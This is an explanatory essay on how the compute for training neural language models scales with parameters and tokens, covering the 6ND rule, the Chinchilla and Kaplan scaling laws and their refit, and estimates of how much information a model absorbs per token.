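# Does the cost of training a neural network have to grow with model size times data size?

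## What training a model costs, and what is being asked

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values from examples. The number of parameters, N, ranges from under a billion to more than a trillion in today's language models. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which most of the arithmetic is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of parameters.

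A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on 96 gigabytes of web pages, whose 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens a model processes in training, including repeats. For example, an annex on estimating computation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a model of 2.6 billion parameters trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

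At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on the token that does come next is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, so a token assigned probability one half has a loss of 1 bit, and one assigned probability one quarter has a loss of 2 bits. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used would have a loss of 15.6 bits per token. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) uses bits per byte of text to compare models that split text differently.

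The last unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. It measures an amount of arithmetic, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Training compute, C, is the total FLOP used in a training run.

### One step of gradient descent

Training uses gradient descent, which repeats three steps on one batch of tokens after another. In the forward pass, the computer runs the batch (about half a million tokens in most of the runs by Kaplan and colleagues) through the network to get predictions and a loss. The backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each parameter. Finally, the update moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

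The backward pass already uses an efficient algorithm, backpropagation, which finds all N slopes with roughly as much computation as two forward passes. The obvious alternative, nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network to see how the loss changes, takes N extra forward passes.

### Why the cost is six times parameters times tokens

A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. Each parameter is multiplied by its input, and the product is added to the running sum for its output. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a layer with n parameters needs about 2n FLOP to process one token in the forward pass.

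In the backward pass, the layer receives the slope of the loss with respect to each of its outputs and uses these to compute two sets of slopes. The first set is for its own parameters, and the update needs it to change them. Each parameter's slope is the output's slope times the input that the parameter multiplied, summed over the batch. The second set is for the layer's inputs. These are the outputs of the layer below, which needs their slopes for its own backward calculation. Computing each set takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, as in the forward pass. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, gives the same count for a layer of any kind of network: 2n for the forward pass, 2n for the input slopes, and 2n for the parameter slopes.

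Adding up the layers gives 6N FLOP per token, and over D tokens

C ≈ 6ND.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote the total as 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens in a batch and S is the number of steps. This equals 6ND because B times S is D, so the total doesn't depend on how the tokens are grouped into batches. The update takes a few operations per parameter, but it happens only once per batch, so it is negligible next to the passes for half a million tokens. Liu (2023) explains in *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* that model size and data size are multiplied because every token has to flow through the whole model and "hit" each parameter once.

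That is true of a dense model, which uses nearly all its parameters for every token. Some current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula has to be the number used per token.

DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each token took 6 × 70 billion, or 420 billion FLOP, so the whole run took 420 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The team chose the model size and token count to match the compute budget of an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.

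Chinchilla's recipe of 20 tokens per parameter dates from 2022, and developers now use far more. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected the reported figures for 257 models and found a median of 210 tokens per parameter among dense models of 10 to 100 billion parameters, and about 6,800 among those below 1 billion. At 210 tokens per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model would take 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about ten times as much as Chinchilla. Because the ratio varies so much, size alone is a poor guide to training compute. In the European Commission's annex, a model of 600 million parameters takes more compute than one of 3.8 billion (1.3 × 10²³ FLOP against 7.5 × 10²²), because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

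### What the rule leaves out

The largest omission is part of attention, the mechanism that lets each token in a transformer draw on the tokens before it. Attention compares tokens in pairs, and these comparisons involve no parameters, so an estimate based on the parameter count leaves them out. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open model for writing code, puts the missing compute at 6SdL FLOP per token, where S is the context length (the number of tokens the model takes in at once), d is the width of the network and L is the number of layers. In a standard transformer N is about 12Ld², so the missing compute is S/(12d) times 6N. For a network 8,192 wide, that is 4% with a context of 4,096 tokens, and at about 98,000 tokens the comparisons take as much compute as everything else combined.

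*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model* written at Google DeepMind, puts the crossover lower, at eight times the width, or roughly 64,000 tokens for a network of that size. It counts every pair of tokens, including the half that a language model masks because they would reveal later text, and it assumes a somewhat larger layer. By either estimate, the correction is small for wide networks on ordinary contexts and grows as networks get narrower or contexts get longer. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps the attention term because it deals with small models.

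The European Commission gets this condition wrong. Its annex allows 6ND when the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the context length, but the paper it cites, by Kaplan and colleagues, applies that condition to the width of the network. Under the Commission's wording, a model with a million parameters and a context of a million tokens would qualify, even though attention would make up nearly all of its computation.

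Some versions of the rule also omit embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back. Kaplan and colleagues leave them out of N, while others include them. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, one such table adds 39 million parameters to the other 85 million in a network of 12 layers and width 768. In a network of 80 layers and width 8,192, it adds well under 1%. The choice therefore hardly affects the estimated compute for a large model, but it does affect a trend line fitted to small models and extended to large ones. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same training runs with three different FLOP formulas and got three different slopes.

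Developers also repeat some arithmetic to save memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that storing all of them would take 84 terabytes for a network of 64 layers and width 8,192 with a batch of 4 million tokens. It is often better to discard them and compute them again. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes a system that repeats the whole forward pass, which raises the total arithmetic from about 6ND to about 8ND.

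For forecasting, errors of this size are tolerable. The European Commission itself accepts any estimate that is accurate to within 30%.

### FLOP, dollars and energy

"Cost" can mean at least three quantities here, and they do not always rise and fall together. The number of FLOP depends on the method, the model size and the amount of data. The dollar cost also depends on chip prices and on how efficiently the developer uses the chips, which spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Liu takes about 30% of theoretical peak speed as typical in 2023, while the European Commission assumes 50% in its examples.

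According to Liu, Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, peaks at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, rents for $2 an hour and draws 0.3 kilowatts. At 30% utilisation on these chips, Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP would take 1.8 million chip-hours, cost $3.6 million and use about 540 megawatt-hours of electricity. DeepMind used its own hardware, so this is an illustration, not a record of what it paid. Failures add to the time and cost. Liu notes that Meta's OPT-175B took three months to train and would have taken 33 days without the restarts.

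The money and energy needed to train a model can both fall a lot while the number of FLOP stays the same. According to Liu, the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, known as the Landauer limit. If each operation erases 32 bits, as Liu assumes, the minimum for the Chinchilla run is about 56 kilojoules, less than it takes to boil a cup of water. The A100s would use about 35 million times as much.

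Better chips make each operation cheaper, and will continue to do so regardless of what anyone discovers about learning. How many operations training needs is a separate question. From here on, "cost" means FLOP unless a sentence names another unit.

### A product or a sum

The formula 6ND applies to gradient descent on a dense network, which uses every parameter to process every token, in both the forward and backward passes. Compute therefore scales with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes each token as using the model's parameters and additional tokens as repeating that computation. Since developers usually train larger models on more data, compute grows faster than either model size or data size.

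A training method that uses all the data must read D tokens, and if it produces a model of N parameters it must write N numbers, so it needs at least N + D steps. For Chinchilla this minimum is about 1.5 trillion steps, and the actual run took 400 billion times as many FLOP. An A100 can move 1.6 terabytes per second in and out of its memory. At two bytes for each token and each parameter, it could read all of Chinchilla's data and write all of its parameters in about two seconds, if its memory were large enough to hold them. The full training run would have taken the same A100 two centuries.

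Besides reading the text and writing down the parameters, training has to find parameter values that give a low loss, and the dispute is about how much arithmetic that takes. A program that read the text and wrote down 70 billion random numbers would meet the bound, but the resulting model would be useless.

Suppose standard training on D tokens brings a network of N parameters to a certain loss. Could another procedure reach the same loss with the same data and number of parameters, using compute that grows roughly like N + D? Or does every such procedure need compute that grows like N × D? Growth rates in between are also possible, such as D times the square root of N. Reducing the constant factor from 6 to 3 would be very valuable, but it wouldn't answer the question, because doubling both N and D would still quadruple the compute.

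There is some evidence that the cost has to grow with model size times data size. *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2017) argues, from unproven but widely used conjectures about hard problems, that computing the gradient for just the top layer of a network takes time close to the number of units multiplied by the number of examples. But a learner needs good parameters, and it might be able to find them without computing that gradient. Chinchilla's training used each parameter to process 1.4 trillion tokens. A parameter is a single number that two bytes can store, and it is far from obvious that finding a good value for it required all those tokens.

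## When parameters times data becomes quadratic

How training cost C grows with the number of parameters N depends on whether the number of training tokens D also grows. If D stays fixed, C ≈ 6ND is linear in N. If D grows in proportion to N, the cost is quadratic in N. Cost grows far more steeply with predictive accuracy, because each further cut in error takes a large increase in both parameters and tokens. Writers often confuse these three claims, but the linear one is arithmetic, while the other two need evidence about how networks learn.

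Training compute grew roughly linearly with model size for the largest language models of 2020 to 2022, because they processed similar amounts of data. Hoffmann and colleagues list GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and Gopher at 280 billion, each trained on 300 billion tokens. By 6ND, Gopher took 1.6 times as much compute, the same as the ratio of their sizes. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, processed slightly fewer tokens. If the data instead grows with the model at a constant 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N and the compute is 120N², so a model ten times as large takes a hundred times the compute.

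Why should data grow in proportion to size at all? The literature offers two quite different grounds.

### Networks with more parameters than data

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, start from overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than training examples. Classical statistics predicts that such a network will memorise its examples and do badly on new ones. Gradient descent tends to avoid this, partly through early stopping, and theorists have proved that the extra parameters bring benefits. NoisyStudent, the best image classifier at the time, had 480 million parameters for the 1.2 million labelled photographs of the ImageNet benchmark. To stay overparameterised, a network needs its parameters to grow at least in proportion to the number of examples. The computation needed for training is proportional to parameters times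 examples, so it grows at least as the square of the number of examples.

They then use a result from statistics that the typical error of an estimate falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many examples. The model then needs four times as many parameters too, so training takes at least sixteen times the compute. In their terms, compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

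A small simulation in the paper tested how much data different models needed to recover a linear formula with 1,000 possible parameters, only ten of which mattered. A model limited to the right ten reached a certain accuracy with 15 observations. An ordinary fit of all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations to match it, and a fit that penalised non-zero parameters needed 175. The penalty removed most of the extra demand for data but much less of the extra computation, since the procedure still had to consider all 1,000 parameters. Thompson and colleagues see the same trade-off in deep learning, where a very flexible model can find patterns that no expert put into it but needs more resources, mostly computation.

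To see how practice compares, they searched 1,058 papers for results on five kinds of task. For ImageNet, 62 models were described in enough detail to count the operations in one pass through the network. Among these, compute grew as about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error would take roughly 500 times the compute. A cruder measure of compute, the number of processors times their speed times hours run, gave an exponent of about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering, and around 50 for object detection, translation and tagging names in text. Taken literally, an exponent of 50 means that halving the error takes a million billion times the compute. The three estimates near 50 come from between 13 and 33 models each and deserve little weight. Even the ImageNet fit compares systems that differ in design as well as in compute,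 and compute explained only 43% of the variance in their performance.

Thompson and colleagues extrapolated these curves to lower error rates. Cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion, and reaching 1% would cost about 10²⁰ dollars. These figures are extremely sensitive to the exponent. A fourteenth power gives the factor of 100,000, whereas the ninth power gives about 1,800. An exponential curve fitted the past data about as well and put the cost of the 5% target at 10¹⁹ dollars.

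"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" did not predict that anyone would pay such sums. It used the projections to show how much more efficient the methods of 2020 would have to become. The dollar figures are therefore nearly impossible to test, since someone would have to keep using 2020 methods and spend $100 billion on them. The paper's own data already suggested that the methods would improve. When a time trend was added to the ImageNet fit, three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. At that pace, algorithms alone would supply the factor of 100,000 in fifteen years, by 2035.

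The argument is weak evidence that cost has to grow as the product of model size and data size, because it assumes the product and works out the consequences. Its premise that models are overparameterised also fails for language models, if one token counts as one data point. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so it is far from overparameterised. The justification for quadratic growth in language models comes from experiments instead.

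### Four hundred training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They tried three methods of working out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data.

In the first method, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small for its budget lacks capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too few tokens, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. With both methods, the best model size and the best number of tokens each grew roughly as the square root of compute. Repeating the second method on a different collection of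 web text and on computer code gave similar results.

The third method was to fit one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, the part that remains however large the model and the dataset become. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69 nats, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

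### Dividing a fixed budget

The best division follows from the formula in a few lines. A budget of C = 6ND means that choosing N also fixes D, at C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula gives

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.

As N rises, the parameter penalty shrinks and the token penalty grows. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel. Setting the slope with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives the condition

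αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At the optimum, then, the two penalties are inversely proportional to their exponents, and if the exponents are equal the penalties are equal too. Putting D = C/(6N) back into this condition and solving for N gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) is a constant.

Eliminating C from these two expressions shows that D grows as N^(α/β), so compute grows as N^(1+α/β). This is exactly quadratic only if α equals β. If α were twice β, compute would grow as N^3, and if β were twice α, it would grow as N^1.5. Gradient descent does not require the exponents to be equal. Quadratic growth is an empirical finding about how transformers learn from text, and it is only as accurate as the measurements of α and β.

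Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result at Gopher's compute budget, for which their methods put the best size at 40 to 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla, at the upper end of that range, correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This was only one pair of large runs, with no tests at sizes in between, and Chinchilla's training also had some minor improvements. But a model a quarter of Gopher's size would hardly have scored this much higher if the older practice had been close to optimal.

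### The earlier answer

Two years before, Kaplan and colleagues had found instead that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and give it only 1.8 times as many tokens. This is why so many developers in 2020 and 2021 enlarged their models and left the data at about 300 billion tokens.

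The disagreement came largely from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it during a run, and the loss improves as they do. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, regardless of how much training they wanted to study. Partway through a long schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than it would be in a run planned to end at that point. This made shorter runs look less effective than they are. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also used larger models, mostly above 500 million parameters, whereas many of the earlier runs used models below 100 million. In a direct comparison at 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, beat one with 4.74 billion, close to the size Kaplan and colleagues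 recommended.

If the earlier exponents had been right, the cost of training a language model would grow as N^1.37, not quadratically.

### The refit

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for their formula were wrong, although their main conclusion survives. The two simpler methods pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, but the published formula implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, set out to discover why. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a figure in the paper, reading each loss from the colour of a dot, and fitted the formula again:

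L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

One cause of the discrepancy was rounding the token exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the token penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program stopped too early because the original team averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as one of its lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also explains why the original confidence intervals were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

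With the new constants, the derivation above gives 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens for Gopher's budget, or 18 tokens per parameter. This is very close to the model DeepMind built. The table shows how the compute needed to train a larger model depends on each set of exponents.

| Fit | Best N grows as | Best D grows as | Compute for 10 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 23 times |
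| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest point at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 100 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 110 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 150 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted formula | C^0.51 | C^0.49 | 90 times |

All of these except the oldest are close to a square. Some doubts remain about how far the result extends. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their data, which would make the best models at very large budgets smaller than a straight extrapolation suggests. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) found that the fixed-budget method, which many later studies have copied, is systematically biased when the parameter and token exponents differ. *Skaling* (2026) tested a formula in which parameters and tokens interact, as in one that Kaplan and colleagues used, instead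 of contributing separate penalties. On one large set of runs, its errors were less than half those of the Chinchilla formula when extrapolating to larger models or to more tokens, but the two did about equally well on the farthest extrapolations. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter, though parameters and tokens still grew roughly in proportion.

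### The compute needed to halve the reducible loss

The fitted formula also shows how quickly the reducible loss, the part of the loss above E, falls as compute grows. Along the optimal path, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so the parameter penalty A/N^α falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and the token penalty falls at the same rate. With the original exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, so the reducible loss falls as about C^−0.15.

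Halving the reducible loss means halving both the parameter penalty and the token penalty. The first takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7 times the parameters, and the second takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9 times the tokens. Since compute is proportional to the product of parameters and tokens, it grows about 91 times. With the refitted exponents, the factors are 7.3 and 6.7, and compute grows 49 times. Much of this increase comes from multiplying the two factors. If compute grew with the sum of parameters and tokens instead, the same improvement would take about seven times the compute under the refitted exponents.

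The refitted formula requires more compute than the original for the same absolute reduction in loss, even though halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute under the refit and 91 times under the original. The refit has a higher irreducible loss, which leaves less to halve. For the best model at Gopher's budget, it gives a total loss of 1.97 nats, of which 0.157 is reducible. Halving that removes 0.079 nats. Under the original constants (before rounding), 0.225 nats are reducible at the same budget, and removing 0.079 of them takes only 16 times the compute, rather than 49.

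Using 49 times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.079 nats, or 4% of the total, but small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. Under the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.03 nats below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU.

These rates are steeper than the theoretical minimum that Thompson and colleagues gave. Hoffmann and colleagues note that theory allows both α and β to be as high as 1/2, at least for simple networks and standard training methods, though the measured exponents are closer to 1/3. With exponents of 1/2, the reducible loss would fall as C^−0.25, so halving it would take 16 times the compute, which is the same fourth-power rule.

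Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a curve with no irreducible loss. The whole loss falls as C^−0.050, so halving it takes about a million times the compute. They knew this could not continue, because text is never perfectly predictable. They also noticed that their rule gives a model too little data to reach the losses the curve predicts, and calculated that the trend had to break by about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher used two thirds of that amount the following year.

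### Twenty tokens per parameter is a choice

As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio of 20 is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers also have to pay to run their models. Running a model takes about 2N FLOP for each token it processes or generates, so a smaller model uses less compute per token, and it fits on cheaper hardware.

The blog Educating Silicon used the refitted constants to calculate how much compute it takes to reach the same loss with a model that is not the optimal size.

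| Parameters, relative to the optimum | Training compute | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 times | 0.57 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 8.9 times |
| 0.2 | 15 times | 77 times |

Making a model slightly smaller than the optimal size takes little extra training compute to reach the same loss. Halving it takes a quarter more. For a model like Chinchilla, halving the size would save 70 billion FLOP per token in use, which would offset the extra training compute after about 2.2 trillion tokens. The extra compute rises steeply as the model shrinks further. Below about 15% of the optimal size, the parameter term alone exceeds the whole reducible loss of the optimal model, so under the formula no amount of data can bring the smaller model to the same loss.

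Developers have moved a long way in this direction. By 2024 Meta had trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 200 tokens per parameter, and Microsoft had trained a Phi-3 model, small enough for a phone, on about 870. The medians in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* show that such ratios are now normal. The European Commission gives a more extreme example, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended fewer tokens, 21 trillion, for a model with a trillion parameters.

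Under the refitted formula, a model of about 3.5 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with roughly one eightieth of the training compute. The developer's smaller model uses nearly 6 billion fewer FLOP for each token it processes in use, so it would have to process about 22 trillion tokens to make up for the extra training compute. This estimate is rough, because 60,000 tokens per parameter is far outside the range of the runs used to fit the formula. A developer who wants a model that fits on a phone may not care about total compute.

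Training compute grows with the square of model size at any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. At 210 tokens per parameter, the median among the larger dense models, it is 1,260N² instead of 120N², and doubling the model still quadruples it. But the ratio developers use falls as models get larger. At the median ratios, a model with half a billion parameters would get 3.4 trillion tokens and one with 30 billion would get 6.3 trillion. The larger model has 60 times the parameters but less than twice the data, so it takes about 110 times as much compute to train, compared with 3,600 times if the ratio were constant. Among the models that developers release today, training compute is therefore much closer to linear in model size than to quadratic. It grows quadratically when a developer keeps raising the compute budget and wants the lowest loss possible at each budget.

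## How much information a data point carries

The amount a model can learn from one token is a small fraction of the bits it takes to write the token down. This amount partly determines whether each parameter needs 20 or more tokens of training text.

### From 16 bits to a tenth of a bit

Toby Ord gives three successively lower limits on the information a model can gain from one token in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits if all are equally likely. Because some tokens are much more common than others, a code that gives the common ones shorter names needs only about 11 bits on average. A well-trained model also uses the preceding text, which lowers the average to about 3 bits. On average, a model cannot gain more information from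 a token than it was missing beforehand, so Ord takes 3 bits as the most it can gain per token for most of its training.

The model can learn nothing from most of those 3 bits. Each toss of a fair coin carries 1 bit of information, but someone who has watched a million tosses can predict the next one no better than someone who has watched none. Text contains many similarly unpredictable details, such as a stranger's phone number or a writer's choice between two synonyms. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, Chinchilla's loss is 2.85 bits per token, of which 2.63 are irreducible. About half of the remaining 0.22 bits comes from the model's limited size, so more data could remove only the other 0.11 bits per token.

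The boundary between noise and structure is not fixed. The original constants put the irreducible loss at 2.44 bits rather than 2.63, a difference almost as large as Chinchilla's remaining reducible loss. A different kind of learner might also be able to predict some of what is effectively noise for a transformer.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this dependence on the learner into their definition. They point to pseudorandom number generators, short programs whose output no practical test can tell apart from coin tosses. A learner with unlimited computing power could work out the program and predict everything, but to any real learner the output is noise. Finzi and colleagues therefore set a compute limit and, among the programs that can predict the data within it, choose the one that minimizes the length of the program plus the bits needed to encode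 the data using its predictions. They call the length of that program epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this much compute can find. The bits needed to encode the data are noise to that learner.

### Reading absorbed information off a loss curve

Nobody can search through every program, but a method called prequential coding uses a training run to estimate how much a model has learned. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) showed that it works well with deep networks.

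Suppose two people have identical copies of an untrained network and of the program that trains it. One of them wants to send the other a long text in as few bits as possible. She encodes the first token using the network's probabilities, which takes as many bits as the network's loss on that token. Both of them then train their copies on the token, so the copies stay identical. She encodes the second token with the updated network, and they continue to the end of the text. He now has the whole text and a trained network, although she never sent him the network. The number of bits she sent is the sum of all the losses, or the area under the loss curve.

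If the receiver had started with the trained network, the sender could have sent the same text at the final loss for every token. The extra bits were needed to convey the network, so their number is an estimate of the information it absorbed. On a plot of loss against tokens, that number is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) defines the description length of a trained model in the same way.

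Blier and Ollivier applied the method to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Sending the labels uncompressed would take about 199,000 bits. Their prequential code took 4,100 bits, and the resulting network classified 99.5% of new images correctly. The network therefore learned at most 4,100 bits from the labels, or about 0.07 bits per image.

How much a network absorbs from its data depends on how far and for how long its loss falls, not on how high the loss is. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Under a rule that produces repeating patterns, the loss dropped almost at once and then stayed flat, so the networks absorbed little. Under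 a rule that produces apparent chaos, the loss stayed high, and they absorbed almost nothing. Under a third rule, which creates moving shapes that collide and interact, the loss kept falling slowly, so the area between the loss curve and its final value, which measures how much the networks absorbed, was large.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses "absorbed" only to refer to how much better a particular algorithm predicts the data. The term does not cover meaning or how the network represents what it has learned.

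### The calculation for Chinchilla

The Chinchilla law gives the loss after u tokens as E + A/N^α + B/u^β. At the end of training, u equals D. Subtracting the final loss removes both the irreducible loss and the parameter penalty, which are the same throughout the run, and leaves

B/u^β − B/D^β.

Adding this up over all the tokens from 0 to D gives

B·D^(1−β)/(1−β) − B·D^(1−β) = B·D^(1−β) · β/(1−β).

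The result is in nats. Finzi and colleagues derive the same expression and use it to estimate that a trillion tokens of text contain more learnable structure than a trillion tokens of images or video.

Chinchilla was trained on D = 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, B/D^β is 0.163 nats and β/(1−β) is 0.389, so the model absorbed 0.063 nats per token, or 0.09 bits. Over the whole run, that is 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, or 16 gigabytes. The table repeats the calculation with the unrounded token exponent and with the refitted constants.

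| Constants | Absorbed bits | Bits per token | Bits per parameter | FLOP per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 0.09 | 1.8 | 4.6 × 10¹² |
| The same, with the exponent unrounded | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 0.08 | 1.6 | 5.1 × 10¹² |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 8.7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.06 | 1.2 | 6.7 × 10¹² |

These figures are calculated from a fitted formula, and nobody has measured them. If they are roughly right, the model absorbed about 3% of the bits needed to encode its training text, and each absorbed bit took several trillion operations.

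The compute needed per bit also rises with scale. Training a model ten times as large on ten times as much data takes 100 times the compute, but with the published constants, absorbed information grows only as D^0.72, a factor of 5.2. Each bit therefore takes 19 times as much compute.

### How far to trust the estimate

The formula fails near the start of training. Below about 800,000 tokens, it gives a higher loss than a model would get by treating every token as equally likely, but those tokens contribute almost nothing to the total. The shortest runs used to fit the formula had 5 billion tokens, and the tokens before that point supply only 5% of Chinchilla's estimated area, or 7% with the refitted constants.

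A more serious problem is that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to the final losses of finished runs. The loss in a single long run stays above the formula's prediction until the learning rate comes down, so the real area is larger. The estimate is so small compared with the loss that even a slight gap would change it a lot. If the loss were 0.05 nats above the prediction for most of the run, absorbed information would rise by about 0.07 bits per token, nearly doubling the figure from the published constants.

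The area also errs in the other direction because it is the difference between two code lengths. Each is only an upper limit on the true information, and the difference between two upper limits need not be a limit on anything. Finzi and colleagues developed a stricter method, in which a network learns from text generated by a second network that is trained on real data. The sender has to encode only the difference between the two networks' predictions. This method is usually two to ten times slower than ordinary training. On most of their datasets, the area under the loss curve was several times larger than the stricter figure. If the same is true of Chinchilla, it absorbed something like 0.02 bits per token.

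*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the area is an upper bound on one particular description length of the trained parameters, measured relative to the parameters that the same algorithm tends to produce from the same inputs.

Small models trained on huge datasets show how loose such a bound can be. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, the formula gives more than 1,000 absorbed bits per parameter, although a developer can store each parameter in 16 bits. Part of this gap must arise because the formula does not hold so far from the runs it was fitted to. The rest arises because the area includes the extra loss from learning slowly. An ideal learner could start by treating every possible setting of the parameters as equally likely, then update those probabilities as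 it read the text. Over the whole run, its total loss would exceed that of the best setting by at most 16 bits per parameter. Gradient descent has no such guarantee. But the ideal learner would have to track 2^(16N) settings for a model with N parameters, which would take an impossible amount of computation.

### How much a parameter can hold

Two groups have measured storage capacity directly. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on biographies of invented people and counted how many bits of the facts the models could reproduce. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Storing the parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 did not reduce the 2-bit capacity.

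Morris and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings. Nothing in one random string helps predict another, so any fall in the loss must come from memorising. As they enlarged the dataset, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

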